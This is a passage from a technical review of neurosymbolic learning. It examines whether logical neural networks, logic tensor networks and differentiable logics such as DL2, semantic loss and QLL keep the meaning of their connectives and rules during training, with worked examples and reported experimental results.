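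To allow this, Riegel and colleagues add a slack variable s for each weight w, which sets how far the gate may violate the condition on that input. Training adds a penalty proportional to s times w. The penalty is zero if s is 0, in which case the gate obeys the original constraint, or if w is 0, in which case the operand is removed. Otherwise, the gate can violate the constraint if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Training with slack variables therefore encourages the gate to obey the constraint but no longer guarantees it. Riegel and colleagues say that the extra parameters hinder interpretability and encourage overfitting.

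### The tailored activation function

Their alternative removes the need for constraints by letting the output function depend on the weights. An "or" neuron computes the weighted sum of its inputs and converts the sum to a truth value along three straight segments, which join four points:

- a sum of 0 gives 0
- the sum that results when every input is only just false gives 1 − α
- the sum that results when the input with the largest weight is only just true, and the rest are 0, gives α
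- the sum of all the weights gives 1

When a weight changes, the points move with it. Riegel and colleagues write that this construction "guarantees classical inputs produce classical results without the need for constraints".

An OR neuron can stop computing OR when one of its inputs has a small weight. Suppose a neuron for "A or B" has α = 0.9, a weight of 1 for A and a weight of 0.1 for B. If A is false (0) and B is true (1), the weighted sum is 0.1. The output reaches 0.1 only when the sum is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, so here it is 0.1 × 0.1/0.11, or about 0.09. This is below 1 − α = 0.1, so the neuron treats "A or B" as false although B is true.

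| Weight of B (A has weight 1) | Output when A is 0 and B is 1 | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | true |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | neither |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | false |

With a weight of 0.5, the result is neither clearly true nor clearly false, so it is not classical even in a loose sense. In a two-input gate, the claim holds for inputs of exactly 0 and 1 only while the smaller weight is at least α times the larger. An AND gate has a corresponding problem. With weights of 1 and 0.1, it outputs 0.91 when A is true and B is false.

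The cause is the third point, which depends only on the largest weight. Riegel and colleagues chose it deliberately, and they acknowledge in an appendix that a gate with unequal weights can depart from the classical truth table. They call this desirable. If the third point depended on the smallest weight instead, an operand that training had almost eliminated could still determine the output. Under their choice, an operand's influence fades with its weight, and when B's weight reaches 0 the gate outputs the value of A.

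This is a good defence of the design as a way of learning, since a low weight should mean that an operand matters little, but the formula as written can still be wrong. A neuron labeled "A or B" with weights of 1 and 0.1 computes "A" on classical inputs, just as the KBANN gate labeled "B and C" came to compute "B". Someone who reads the weights along with the formula can correct it by crossing out B. At a weight of 0.5, no such correction is possible, because no classical formula describes the gate.

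Designers can make such changes less likely through their choice of α. Riegel and colleagues describe this as a choice between trusting the rules and trusting the facts. At α = 1, the output function is flat where inputs are classical, so those inputs give training no signal to change the weights. Riegel and colleagues suggest this may suit regulated settings where rules have to stay fixed. When α is near its minimum, the weights adapt quickly, which suits machine-generated rules that may be wrong.

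### A logic for weighted formulas

One could also object that "or" with weights of 1 and 0.1 is a separate connective with its own exact meaning, so it is a mistake to judge it by the truth table of ordinary "or". Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020), in *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*, give this view a mathematical basis. They set out one axiom and six rules of inference for a broad class of fuzzy logics and prove that the system is sound and complete, meaning that it derives only what follows from the premises and can derive anything that follows from finitely many premises. They then extend the proof to weighted formulas.

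Each sentence in Fagin and colleagues' logic lists several formulas and the combinations of truth values they may take. It specifies combinations because the value of one formula can limit the value of another. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, "A or B" has the value 0.5 exactly when the values of A and B add up to 0.5. Limiting A and B separately to the interval from 0 to 0.5 would also allow both to be 0.3, which add up to 0.6. Fagin and colleagues prove that no finite combination of separate statements about A and about B can express this constraint.

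The same difficulty affects the bounds in an LNN. Suppose nothing is known about A, so its bounds are 0 and 1. The upward pass also gives "A or not A" the bounds 0 and 1, because it treats the two operands as if they could vary independently. But their values always add up to 1, so in unweighted Łukasiewicz logic the formula is always fully true. The axiom system derives this, but the upward pass does not. Fagin and colleagues conclude that their result provides sound and complete inference for LNNs, but the completeness applies only to the axiom system, not to the two-pass algorithm. They also give a decision procedure based on linear programming, which handles weights as long as they are fixed rational numbers and the weighting is essentially linear. Its running time can grow exponentially.

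The theorem guarantees correct reasoning with whatever connectives the network's weights define, but it does not show that training should have produced those weights. If B is true and has a weight of 0.1, a network that reasons correctly in this weighted logic will not infer that "A or B" is true.

### What training did to the smokers

The best evidence on a trained LNN comes from the experiment with the invented world of eight people, named a to h. Riegel and colleagues used five plausible axioms in two runs and added three more in two others. A program for Markov logic, a system that attaches weights to whole formulas, had found the three added axioms in the data. With each set of axioms, training could change both the gates' weights and the bounds in one run, and only the bounds in the other. The training objective rewarded removing contradictions, staying close to the original facts,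 and keeping the bounds tight.

Before training, the eight axioms produced 121 contradictions. After 100 rounds, none were left. Training achieved this by lowering the guaranteed truth of the axioms and loosening the facts:

| Axiom | Contradictions before training | Lower bound afterwards, weights trained | Lower bound afterwards, weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is their own friend | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
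| Friendship is mutual | 0 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Friends of smokers smoke | 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Smokers have cancer | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Machine-found axiom about cancer | 51 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Machine-found axiom about smoking | 66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The other two axioms caused no contradictions and kept a bound of 1. Nearly all the contradictions came from two axioms that no expert had written.

The gates hardly changed. In the run with eight axioms and trainable weights, all the learned weights were between 0.96 and 1. They could move at all because the training method passed correction signals through the flat parts of the output function. Even this small shift breaks the constraints, because the experiment used an α of 1, which requires an "or" to output exactly 1 when any operand is true, and a true operand with a weight of 0.96 produces only 0.96. Rounding the outputs would still recover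 the original connectives.

The axioms changed far more. In the original data, persons f and g smoke but don't have cancer, which accounts for the two contradictions with "smokers have cancer". In the run with five axioms and trainable weights, the lower bound of this axiom fell to 0.57. The value of "f smokes" fell to between 0.58 and 0.82, and "f has cancer" rose to between 0.16 and 0.42. The if-then gate still works as an if-then. Lower bounds of 0.58 for "f smokes" and 0.57 for the axiom give a lower bound of 0.58 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.15 for "f has cancer", close to the 0.16 in the results. This bound is too weak to cause a contradiction.

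The experiment therefore preserved the connectives but weakened what the knowledge base asserts. With a lower bound of 0.50, the rule implies only that the value for cancer is between 0.5 and 1, even for someone who is certainly a smoker, and that range counts as unknown. The formula keeps its name and its gates still work, but it no longer settles any case. In the terms of Odense and d'Avila Garcez, the trained network is at best a neural model of a weaker knowledge base, in which the rule is at least half true, and not of the original, in which the rule is true.

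The LNN records the weakening of an axiom in a single number, its lower bound, which is much easier to check than a shift spread over many weights. However, the bound gives little indication of how often the axiom is false. "Friendship is mutual" caused no contradictions, yet its bound fell to 0.51, while the axiom behind 66 contradictions stayed at 0.80. One likely reason is that mutual friendship supplies many of the friendships that trigger the other axioms, so weakening it removes contradictions elsewhere. A low bound therefore shows that loosening the axiom helped the network as a whole.

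Riegel and colleagues suggest that training the gates' weights may reduce the need to loosen the axioms. Their results support this for the two machine-found axioms, which kept slightly higher bounds when the weights were trainable. The other four axioms in the table ended up with lower bounds, two of them much lower.

In a separate test, contradictions did identify the faulty axiom. Riegel and colleagues built an LNN for a synthetic university database with 102,707 facts and inserted a false axiom that people receive their degrees from persons. Contradictions appeared at the corresponding neuron. Once its weight had been reduced enough to switch it off, the network answered all 14 benchmark queries correctly. The test involved only one simple error, and the researchers had added another axiom, that no university is a person, to ensure the error caused a conflict.

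Riegel and colleagues note that designers can keep trusted facts fixed during training. They also recommend leaving the parameters untrained in formulas that serve as requirements on the network's behaviour, so that "optimization cannot turn the logical loss function off". If training can move the bounds on a safety rule, it may satisfy the rule by ceasing to assert it.

### Learned weights in later work

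Later researchers have mostly used LNNs to learn rules, so training is meant to change the formula. Sen and colleagues start from a template such as "R holds between X and Z if P holds between X and Y and Q holds between Y and Z", in which P can stand for any of several known predicates. Training chooses the predicates and adjusts the connectives together. The "and" and "or" neurons obey the constraints, but the neuron that fills the slot P only has to avoid negative weights, because it selects a predicate and has no connective to preserve. If it ends up with substantial weights on two predicates, the "and" above it is still sound, but one of its operands is a mixture that matches no named predicate. Sen and colleagues introduced this neuron because the usual method of selection tends to spread weight over many predicates. They call the resulting rules highly interpretable and report relative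 improvements of 4 to 16% over earlier rule-based methods at filling gaps in databases of facts. These improvements measure accuracy, not whether the gates match their labels.

*Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) gives the clearest account of what the weights do in practice. Graf and Emami trained LNNs to control heating and cooling in simulated buildings. In one test, a switch turned on the heat, and the network had to learn when pulling it has an effect. The template was "the day is cold and the day is red", where "red" was irrelevant. After training on all four combinations of the two conditions, the weight of "red" was 0 and the rule was just "cold". In another test, the template was "if it is hot and power is cheap, or if two meaningless conditions hold, turn on the cooling", and training removed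 the meaningless half.

Graf and Emami report that the learned weights almost always ended at 0 or 1. When that happens, the original formula is wrong, but a reader can correct it by deleting every operand with a weight of 0. An "and" with a zero weight also violates their listed constraints for an "and" gate, so their networks can't have kept to those constraints throughout. They attribute the weights of 0 and 1 partly to the tasks, which had complete, unambiguous data or an optimal solution that was itself a simple rule. They consider the question far from settled for complex systems with noisy and incomplete data, and they think that more learnable representations are generally less interpretable.

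Other designs deliberately push the weights towards whole numbers. In *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features*, Kusters, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the Łukasiewicz "and" in a rule-learning network that is not an LNN. They lower a temperature setting during training, which moves the network's weights closer to 0 or 1. They state that the network is not guaranteed to agree with its decoded rule during training, but they found the difference negligible at the final, very low temperature.

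Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, works with neurons that compute a logical connective exactly when their weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the bias has a matching whole-number value. He compared three ways of driving weights to whole numbers on six standard datasets, with ten trials on each. One method, which computes outputs with rounded weights but applies corrections to an unrounded copy, reached whole numbers in every trial and had the best overall accuracy. The original method, a faster relative of gradient descent, does not guarantee whole-number weights, although it recovered an exact formula with 97.2% accuracy on one artificial problem. Leandro also proves that certain neurons, which add a layer's input to its output with both weights fixed at 1, compute either "and" or "or" once their bias is a suitable whole number, whatever the weights inside the layer. The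 layer itself may still have no exact logical reading.

Leandro has two measures that come close to a test for drift. One adds up the squared distances between the weights and the nearest whole numbers. The other scores how similar a neuron's outputs are to those of a candidate formula, with 1 for identical outputs. This score is e to the power of minus the average error, so it can't fall below about 0.37. But both measures compare the neuron with whichever formula is nearest, so a gate that began as an exact "and" and ended as an exact "or" would get a perfect result on each.

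A similar limitation applies to *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), which extends a different family of networks with "not" operations and biases that account for unobserved data. The paper reports better results than earlier methods at discovering Boolean networks, and relevant rules on medical and industrial examples. The networks learn a logical structure from data, so these results are not evidence about what happens to formulas that someone wrote beforehand.

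No study appears to have measured drift in LNN gates by training a network on realistic data and then counting the gates that no longer match their labels on classical inputs. The test would take little computation, because raising an input never lowers the output of an "or". One can therefore check an "or" gate by switching on each input alone and then switching all of them off. With ten inputs, this takes 11 checks instead of the 1,024 in the full truth table. An "and" gate takes the same number of checks, switching off each input alone and then switching all of them on.

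## Do "for all" and "if-then" keep their meaning in logic tensor networks?

The connectives and quantifiers of a logic tensor network (LTN) are fixed functions, unlike the gates of a logical neural network, which training can change. They can still differ in meaning from the words they stand for, and even a function that matches its word can cause training to change the predicates in ways the designers did not intend.

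### From formulas to a training objective

In an LTN, a variable such as x stands for a list of examples, for instance the people in a dataset. To evaluate "for all x, if x smokes, x has cancer", the program works from the inside out:

1. The neural networks for "smokes" and "has cancer" each give every person a truth value.
2. The function for "if-then" turns the two values into one value per person.
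3. The function for "for all" turns the values of all the people into one number, the satisfaction level of the formula.
4. A last function, usually the same one as for "for all", combines the satisfaction levels of all the formulas in the knowledge base.

Gradient descent then adjusts the predicates to raise the final number.

Labels also enter the objective as formulas. Badreddine and colleagues give the example of a classifier for points in a square, whose knowledge base states that every positive example belongs to the class and that no negative example does. When a knowledge base also contains rules from experts, the rules and the labels count towards the same total, and training can raise that total by satisfying one more and the other less.

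A classifier can be fully accurate even when the formulas' satisfaction levels are well below 1. If it outputs 0.6 for every positive example and 0.4 for every negative one, it classifies all of them correctly, yet both formulas have a satisfaction level of only 0.6. The level also depends on the examples in the list. As van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen observe in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), different batches of data give the same formula different truth values. The level on the listed examples therefore does not establish whether the formula holds on new inputs.

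### "For all" as an average

LTNs usually compute "for all" with a function called the p-mean error. For n examples with truth values a₁ to aₙ, it is

1 − ((1/n) × Σ(1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

The function for "for all" subtracts each example's truth value from 1, raises the result to a power p that the designers choose, averages these powers, takes the p-th root and subtracts it from 1. At p = 1 the function is the ordinary average of the truth values, and as p grows it approaches their minimum.

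Suppose a rule is fully true of 99 people and fully false of one. In classical logic, the "for all" statement is then false. The p-mean error at p = 2 averages the squared shortfalls from full truth (0.01), takes the square root (0.1) and subtracts it from 1, which gives a truth value of 0.9. At p = 6, the truth value is about 0.54.

| How the network computes "for all" | 99 examples at 1, one at 0 | 100 examples at 0.9 |
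|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| p-mean error, p = 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| p-mean error, p = 6 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0 | 0.00003 |

At p = 2, a satisfaction level of 0.9 can mean that one person in a hundred breaks the rule outright or that everyone falls slightly short of it. In classical logic, "all smokers have cancer" and "Alice smokes" imply that Alice has cancer. A satisfaction level of 0.9 for the rule about smokers does not support that conclusion, because Alice may be the exception.

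If p is known, the satisfaction level still limits how many examples can have low truth values. At a satisfaction level of v, the share of examples with a truth value of t or lower is at most ((1 − v)/(1 − t))^p. With v = 0.9, up to 4% of the examples can have a truth value of 0.5 or lower when p = 2, but fewer than one in 10,000 can when p = 6. The same satisfaction level therefore sets a much stricter limit when p is higher. Badreddine and colleagues allow a different p for each formula, and they write that a low p in effect means the property holds for some x, while a higher p may mean "most".

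"There is" has a similar problem. It is usually computed as the p-th root of the average of aᵢ^p. If exactly one person in a hundred has the property, "there is" should be true, but the function returns 0.1 at p = 2 and 0.46 at p = 6. It reaches 1 only when everyone has the property. Van Krieken and colleagues note that "for all" and "there is" are the same function at p = 1.

With both the minimum and the product, one complete exception makes "for all" false, as in classical logic, but both are hard to train with. With the minimum, only the example with the lowest value produces a correction, and that example may be a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. With the product, the correction for each example is proportional to the product of all the other examples' values, so every correction vanishes when two examples are at 0. The product of many numbers below 1 also soon becomes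 too small for a computer to represent. Łukasiewicz logic, which logical neural networks use, is the hardest to train with. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for n examples, its "for all" produces a correction for only one in n! of the possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten examples.

Taking the logarithm of the product solves most of these problems. The log-product is as strict as the product, and it gives the largest corrections to the examples with the lowest values. A strict "for all" can therefore be easy to train. But the result is a negative number instead of a truth value, so it can't be an input to another connective. A formula such as "all x are P, or all y are Q" has to be rewritten first.

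### An "and" that is not a t-norm

Badreddine and colleagues recommend product-based functions for the connectives: 1 − a for "not a", ab for "a and b", a + b − ab for "a or b", and 1 − a + ac for "if a then c". When every input is 0 or 1, these functions match the classical truth tables.

Training cannot change the inputs a and b of the product when both are 0, because the correction to each is proportional to the other. The stable version of "and" therefore replaces each input a by (1 − ε)a + ε, where ε is a very small number, before multiplying. This version is not a t-norm, because a t-norm must leave a statement's value unchanged when the statement is joined to a fully true one. With ε = 0.0001, "false and true" is 0.0001 instead of 0. The error is harmless in a short formula but builds up slowly in a long one. A false statement joined to a hundred true ones, one after another, ends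 up at about 0.01.

Fractional inputs cause larger departures from classical logic. "If A then A" is classically true whatever A is, so it should have no effect on training. With the product-based function, its value is 1 − a + a², where a is the truth value of A. This gives 0.75 when a is 0.5. Training can raise the value by moving a towards 0 or 1, so the formula pushes the network to be more confident about A.

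### What "if-then" does to the predicates

Suppose the network gives Alice a = 0.3 for "smokes" and c = 0.05 for "has cancer". The rule "if Alice smokes, she has cancer" has the value 1 − a + ac = 1 − 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. Training can raise this value by lowering the condition a or raising the conclusion c. The gradient is −(1 − c) = −0.95 for a and a = 0.3 for c, so training pushes "smokes" down about three times as hard as it pushes "has cancer" up.

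If gradient descent acted directly on the two truth values, with a step size of 0.1, they would change as follows:

| Step | "Smokes" | "Has cancer" | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

The rule is now fully true of Alice, and the network has learned almost nothing about cancer. It has learned that Alice does not smoke. (In a real network the steps change weights, and labels and other formulas pull on the same predicates.)

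The condition gets the stronger push whenever a + c is below 1, which is usually the case because most predicates are false of most things.

Van Krieken and colleagues discuss this imbalance with the rule "all ravens are black". If the network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, it may have the colour wrong, the object wrong, or both, or it may have found an exception. Non-black things that aren't ravens are far more common than ravens, so the object is most likely not a raven. The right correction is then to lower the truth value of the condition, "this is a raven", which is also a valid inference in classical logic (modus tollens). This correction is wrong when the object really is a white raven. Van Krieken's 2024 thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, opens with a fable in which a learner sees a white raven and is told that it is not a raven. By the end,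 the learner reports only black ravens and its supervisors are satisfied.

Other functions for "if-then" have the same truth table on classical inputs but divide the correction differently. These are the values for Alice:

| Function for "if a then c" | Value at a = 0.3, c = 0.05 | Push down on a | Push up on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-based (Reichenbach): 1 − a + ac | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Łukasiewicz: 1 − a + c, at most 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
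| Kleene-Dienes: the larger of 1 − a and c | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel: 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Goguen: 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.17 | 0.56 | 3.33 |

What the network learns from an "if-then" rule therefore also depends on which function the designer chooses to represent "if-then". Training would raise the truth value of "has cancer" and leave "smokes" unchanged with the Gödel function, but would lower "smokes" and leave "has cancer" unchanged with the Kleene-Dienes function.

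### Rules that hold because nothing meets their condition

If training lowers the truth value of "raven" for every object, "all ravens are black" becomes true because the network no longer classifies anything as a raven. A rule that holds only because its condition is never met is vacuously satisfied. Such a rule is also true in classical logic, so "if-then" has kept its meaning here. But the rule no longer carries any information about the network, because "all ravens are white" is equally true of it.

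Averaging over all examples can give a rule a high truth value even if it fails in every case where it applies. If 1,000 objects include ten ravens, none of them black, the other 990 objects satisfy "if x is a raven, x is black" vacuously, and the formula has a satisfaction level of 0.9 at p = 2. Van Krieken and colleagues similarly note that the rule gets the same truth value from a thousand black ravens as from a thousand non-black objects of other kinds, when each set also includes one non-black raven.

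LTNs partly solve this with guarded quantifiers, which average only over the examples that meet a condition. In the raven example, "for all x that are ravens, x is black" has a satisfaction level of 0. A guard also sends no correction back to the condition, so training can't satisfy the rule by lowering the condition's truth value. Badreddine and colleagues intend guards for conditions with a definite yes-or-no answer, such as whether a person is under ten, although a guard can also test whether a learned predicate exceeds a threshold. If no example passes the guard, "for all" returns 1, so one still has to count the passing examples to detect an empty condition.

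### Tests on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested how these choices affect learning. They trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave it labels for only 1% of the training images. Logical formulas were the only guidance on the other 99%. The main set of formulas used a further learned predicate, "same", for two images that show the same digit:

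- if x is a zero and y is a zero, x and y are the same (and likewise for the other digits)
- if x is a zero and x and y are the same, y is a zero (and likewise)
- if x and y are the same, y and x are the same

Without any formulas, the classifier recognised 95.2% of the test digits. For each set of functions, the researchers recorded the classifier's test accuracy, how the corrections split between conditions and conclusions, and how many corrections agreed with the true labels.

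In the first experiments, all the functions came from a single family, which keeps many of the equivalences of classical logic intact. Only the product family improved clearly on the baseline, with 96.5%. In that run, 92% of the total correction went into lowering the truth values of conditions. About 99% of this was in the right direction, compared with 72% of the correction to conclusions. But lowering the truth value of "x is a zero and y is a zero" for random pairs of images would be right about as often, because 99% of such pairs are not both zeros.

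Trying to remove the imbalance by preventing training from lowering conditions can give poor results. The Gödel function works this way, and it had the worst result in a comparison of "if-then" functions, 90.5%, well below the baseline. The Łukasiewicz function corrects conclusions in the same way but also lowers conditions, and it reached 96.0%. The Goguen function put 99% of its correction into conclusions, nearly all of it in the wrong direction, and reached 93.6%. Rules with digits in the condition can never identify a new example of any digit, yet when the researchers trained with only one kind of formula at a time, these rules did slightly better than those with a digit in the conclusion (95.6% against 95.2%). Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that researchers should embrace learning through modus tollens. This is a problem for an auditor because the most useful corrections can also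 lead to vacuous satisfaction.

The choice of "and" and "or" can matter even more. In a second problem, the formulas defined when two digits add up to 9. With the other functions held constant, the Łukasiewicz "and" and "or" gave an accuracy of 97.0%, while the product versions gave 20.3%, even though the formulas and truth tables were identical. How well the product versions work depends on the functions they are combined with, since the full product family reached 96.1% on the same problem.

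The best combinations mixed functions from different families and, in the researchers' words, "no longer satisfy the usual logical laws". The best result on the first problem, 97.3%, came from a log-product "for all", an "and" and "or" from the Yager family, and a modified product-based "if-then". In classical logic, "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A or B". In this combination, when A and B are both 0.5, "if A then B" is 0.91 and "not A or B" is 0.71. A designer who replaces a formula with a logically equivalent one will therefore change what the network learns. With both sets of formulas, a similar mixed combination reached 98.0%, the highest accuracy in the study.

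These experiments measure only how well the network recognises digits, so they can't establish whether the mixed combinations also produce networks that break more of the formulas.

### Sigmoidal implications

Van Krieken and colleagues proposed the modified "if-then" to correct the imbalance. The ordinary product-based function still produces a push after a rule is satisfied. If "raven" and "black" are both 0.01, the rule's value is already 0.99, but the downward push on "raven" is still 0.99. Most objects in a dataset are like this, so together their pushes can outweigh those from the few uncertain cases the network could learn from.

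A sigmoidal implication passes the value of an ordinary "if-then" through an S-shaped curve and rescales the result so that 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. The curve is flat near both ends, so the push on "raven" in this example falls from 0.99 to about 0.11 with the steepness that worked best in the experiments.

The remedy changes how much each example counts, but not how training divides an example's correction between the condition and the conclusion, because the curve multiplies both pushes by the same factor. For Alice, the pushes stay in a ratio of about 0.96 to 0.30, so training still lowers "smokes" about three times as hard as it raises "has cancer". The overall division improves only because examples in which both predicates are near 0 count for less. In the comparison of "if-then" functions, the conclusions' share of the correction rose from 9% to 14%.

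The gain in accuracy was small and depended on the training method. With plain gradient descent, the sigmoidal version reached 97.3%, the ordinary version 96.9% and the Łukasiewicz function 97.0%. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent, the sigmoidal and ordinary versions both reached 96.3%.

### When the rules outvote the labels

An experiment in *logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) shows how far training can favor satisfying a network's rules over fitting its labels. It compared several sets of LTN functions on photographs with boxes around objects and their parts. The network had to assign each box to one of 59 types and decide which boxes were parts of others. Labels covered 5% of the training data. Of the 60 formulas, three expressed the labels and 57 expressed part-whole rules, for example that a cap can only be part of a bottle.

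| Functions | Accuracy on types | Violations of part-whole rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stable product, p = 2 | 1.9% | 1,196 |
| Stable product, p = 6 | 34.5% | 24,325 |
| Product with log-product "for all" | 53.4% | 16,313 |
| logLTN | 55.5% | 10,708 |

By the number of violations, the first network is by far the best. But it had put every object into types that few rules mention, such as "background", and it had decided that nothing was part of anything else. Its 1.9% is hardly better than the 1.7% it would get by giving every box the same type. This is vacuous satisfaction on a large scale. (The violations varied widely over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 2,674.)

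The cause was the function that combines the formulas, which at p = 2 treated the three label formulas as outliers. If all 57 rules are fully true and all three label formulas are fully false, the knowledge base still has a satisfaction level of 0.78 at p = 2. At p = 6 it would be 0.39, so ignoring the labels lowers the level more. The network trained with p = 6 did learn to recognise many types, but it also broke the most rules.

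The log-product has a different weakness. It adds up the logarithms for all examples, so a formula with more examples counts for more. In a clustering task with 801 data points and five clusters, one formula required every cluster to contain at least one point. That formula covered only the five clusters, while the other formulas covered all the points, and the trained network did not follow it.

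The paper's own design, logLTN, computes everything in logarithms and averages them instead of adding them, so the number of examples no longer matters. "For all" then becomes a geometric mean, which is more lenient than a product. If 99 examples have a truth value of 1 and one has 0.01, the product is 0.01 but the geometric mean is 0.95. Training still concentrates on the exception, because its correction is a hundred times as large as any other example's.

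logLTN also gives up some logical laws. With its basic "and" and "or", the product and the maximum, "not (A and B)" has the value 0.75 when A and B are both 0.5, while "not A or not B" has the value 0.5. In classical logic the two are equivalent. Badreddine and colleagues prove that the error always has the same direction. The form that logLTN uses in training, with "not" applied only to atoms, never has a higher value than the original formula. If training satisfies the rewritten formula, the original is at least as true. Few mixed combinations come with a guarantee of this kind.

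On the photographs, logLTN had the highest accuracy on types and 34% fewer violations than the log-product version, but it still violated its part-whole rules more than 10,000 times.

### Rule-based training since logLTN

Later work has moved from the choice of functions to the choice of rules and the weight they get. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, use LTNs to predict from the first events in a case, such as a hospital stay, how the case will end. (They also cite a 2025 system by Mezini and colleagues, which adds temporal-logic constraints to the training of a network that predicts the remaining events of a case.) They compared an LTN trained on the labels alone with one that also had rules, some from automatic analysis of the records and some from experts. These are the accuracies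 for the version built on an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences:

| Event log | Labels only | Labels and all rules | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 82.6% | 21.4% | 89.4% |
| BPIC2012 | 54.2% | 54.5% | 60.3% |
| BPIC2017 | 69.7% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Traffic fines | 67.6% | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the sepsis log, adding the rules cut accuracy from 82.6% to 21.4%. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to vacuous satisfaction, but they don't report how often the rules' conditions were met. In one of their sample rules, the conditions are a patient's age and the time until a drug was given. Training can't change these facts, so it can't satisfy the rule by lowering the condition's truth value, but it can do so by predicting the required outcome for everyone. The 21.4% accuracy is far below chance for a yes-or-no question, which would fit a network that predicts the rarer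 outcome for most patients.

Their two-stage remedy first trains the network for five rounds, with the labels counting for 80% of the objective and the rules for 20%. It then scores each rule on held-out data, drops the rules with low scores and continues training with the rest. This restored the accuracy on every log. On the sepsis log, it also did slightly better than an LSTM without logic, which reached 88.7%. The advantage was greater on a test set with many more cases that follow the rules, where the two-stage method reached 91.5% and the LSTM 81.5%. Only 4% of the training cases followed the rules, so a network trained without the rules had few examples of such behaviour to learn from.

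A rule's score is its average truth value, reduced if that value varies a lot between cases. If no case meets a rule's condition, the rule is fully true of every case, so it gets the highest possible score and is kept. A rule that the records often contradict gets a low score and may be dropped, even if it is a legal or medical requirement that people have been ignoring. The selection therefore keeps the rules the network already satisfied, regardless of how much the designers needed it to obey them.

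## Does a constraint used in training hold on new inputs?

After training, nothing in a logic tensor network checks its answers against the formulas. The logLTN network for photographs still broke its part-whole rules more than 10,000 times, although training had rewarded it for obeying them. Designers who need a rule to hold can also run a formal verifier on the trained network, which looks for a proof that the rule holds or a counterexample. Or they can add a component that blocks forbidden answers whenever the network is used.

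In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) use a small problem that suits all three approaches. They use 340 photographs of dice and train a network to report which faces are visible. The network has six outputs, one per face, and a positive output means "visible". Each photograph shows three faces, and opposite faces can never be visible together, so the network should report exactly one face from each opposite pair (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4). Only 8 of the 64 possible combinations of answers obey this rule.

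### From a rule to a loss

A differentiable logic translates a formula into a loss, a number that gradient descent can lower. The fuzzy logics are one family. DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), which Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, was made for neural networks. Its loss is 0 if the rule holds and positive if it doesn't:

- "a is at most b" becomes a − b, or 0 if that is negative
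- "and" becomes addition
- "or" becomes multiplication

A sum of such losses is 0 only if every part is 0, and a product is 0 if any part is, so a loss of 0 has the classical meaning. DL2 has no general "not" and moves negation into the comparisons instead.

Suppose the output is 2 for face 1 and 1 for face 6, so the network reports both. The rule for this pair is "not both, and at least one". "Not both" requires one output or the other to be at most 0, which gives a loss of 2 × 1 = 2. "At least one" holds and adds 0. The slope of the loss is 1 for face 1 and 2 for face 6, so training pushes down the output for face 6, the less confident answer, twice as hard as the output for face 1.

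Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's output satisfies the rule. Suppose the network gives face 1 a probability of 0.9 and face 6 a probability of 0.6. If the two are treated as independent, the probability that exactly one is visible is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the loss is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. Unlike in most fuzzy logics, rewriting the rule in an equivalent form never changes the loss, because for given probabilities it depends only on which combinations satisfy the rule.

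Flinkow and colleagues propose another translation, quantitative linear logic (QLL). Its values run from minus infinity to plus infinity, and a rule counts as true if its value is 0 or less. The comparison "a is at most b" becomes a − b, even when that is negative. "And" is a smooth version of the larger of two values, (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), and "or" is a smooth version of the smaller, −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)). As p grows, these approach the exact maximum and minimum.

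| Output for face 1 | Output for face 6 | Rule obeyed? | DL2 loss | QLL value, very large p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | yes | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −3 | yes | 0 | −2 |

DL2 gives the same loss whether a constraint is satisfied narrowly or comfortably, so minimizing that loss does not favor a wider margin. QLL's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which matters when a slightly different image could turn a passing value of −0.1 into a positive number.

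### Why a low average can hide violations

This use of a loss is called property-driven training, and it is usually meant to make the rule hold around each training image as well as on it. For each image, the program searches for the slightly altered copy with the highest rule loss. This search, an adversarial attack, follows the slope of the loss upwards. The program adds the loss it finds to the ordinary prediction loss, and gradient descent lowers the average over all images.

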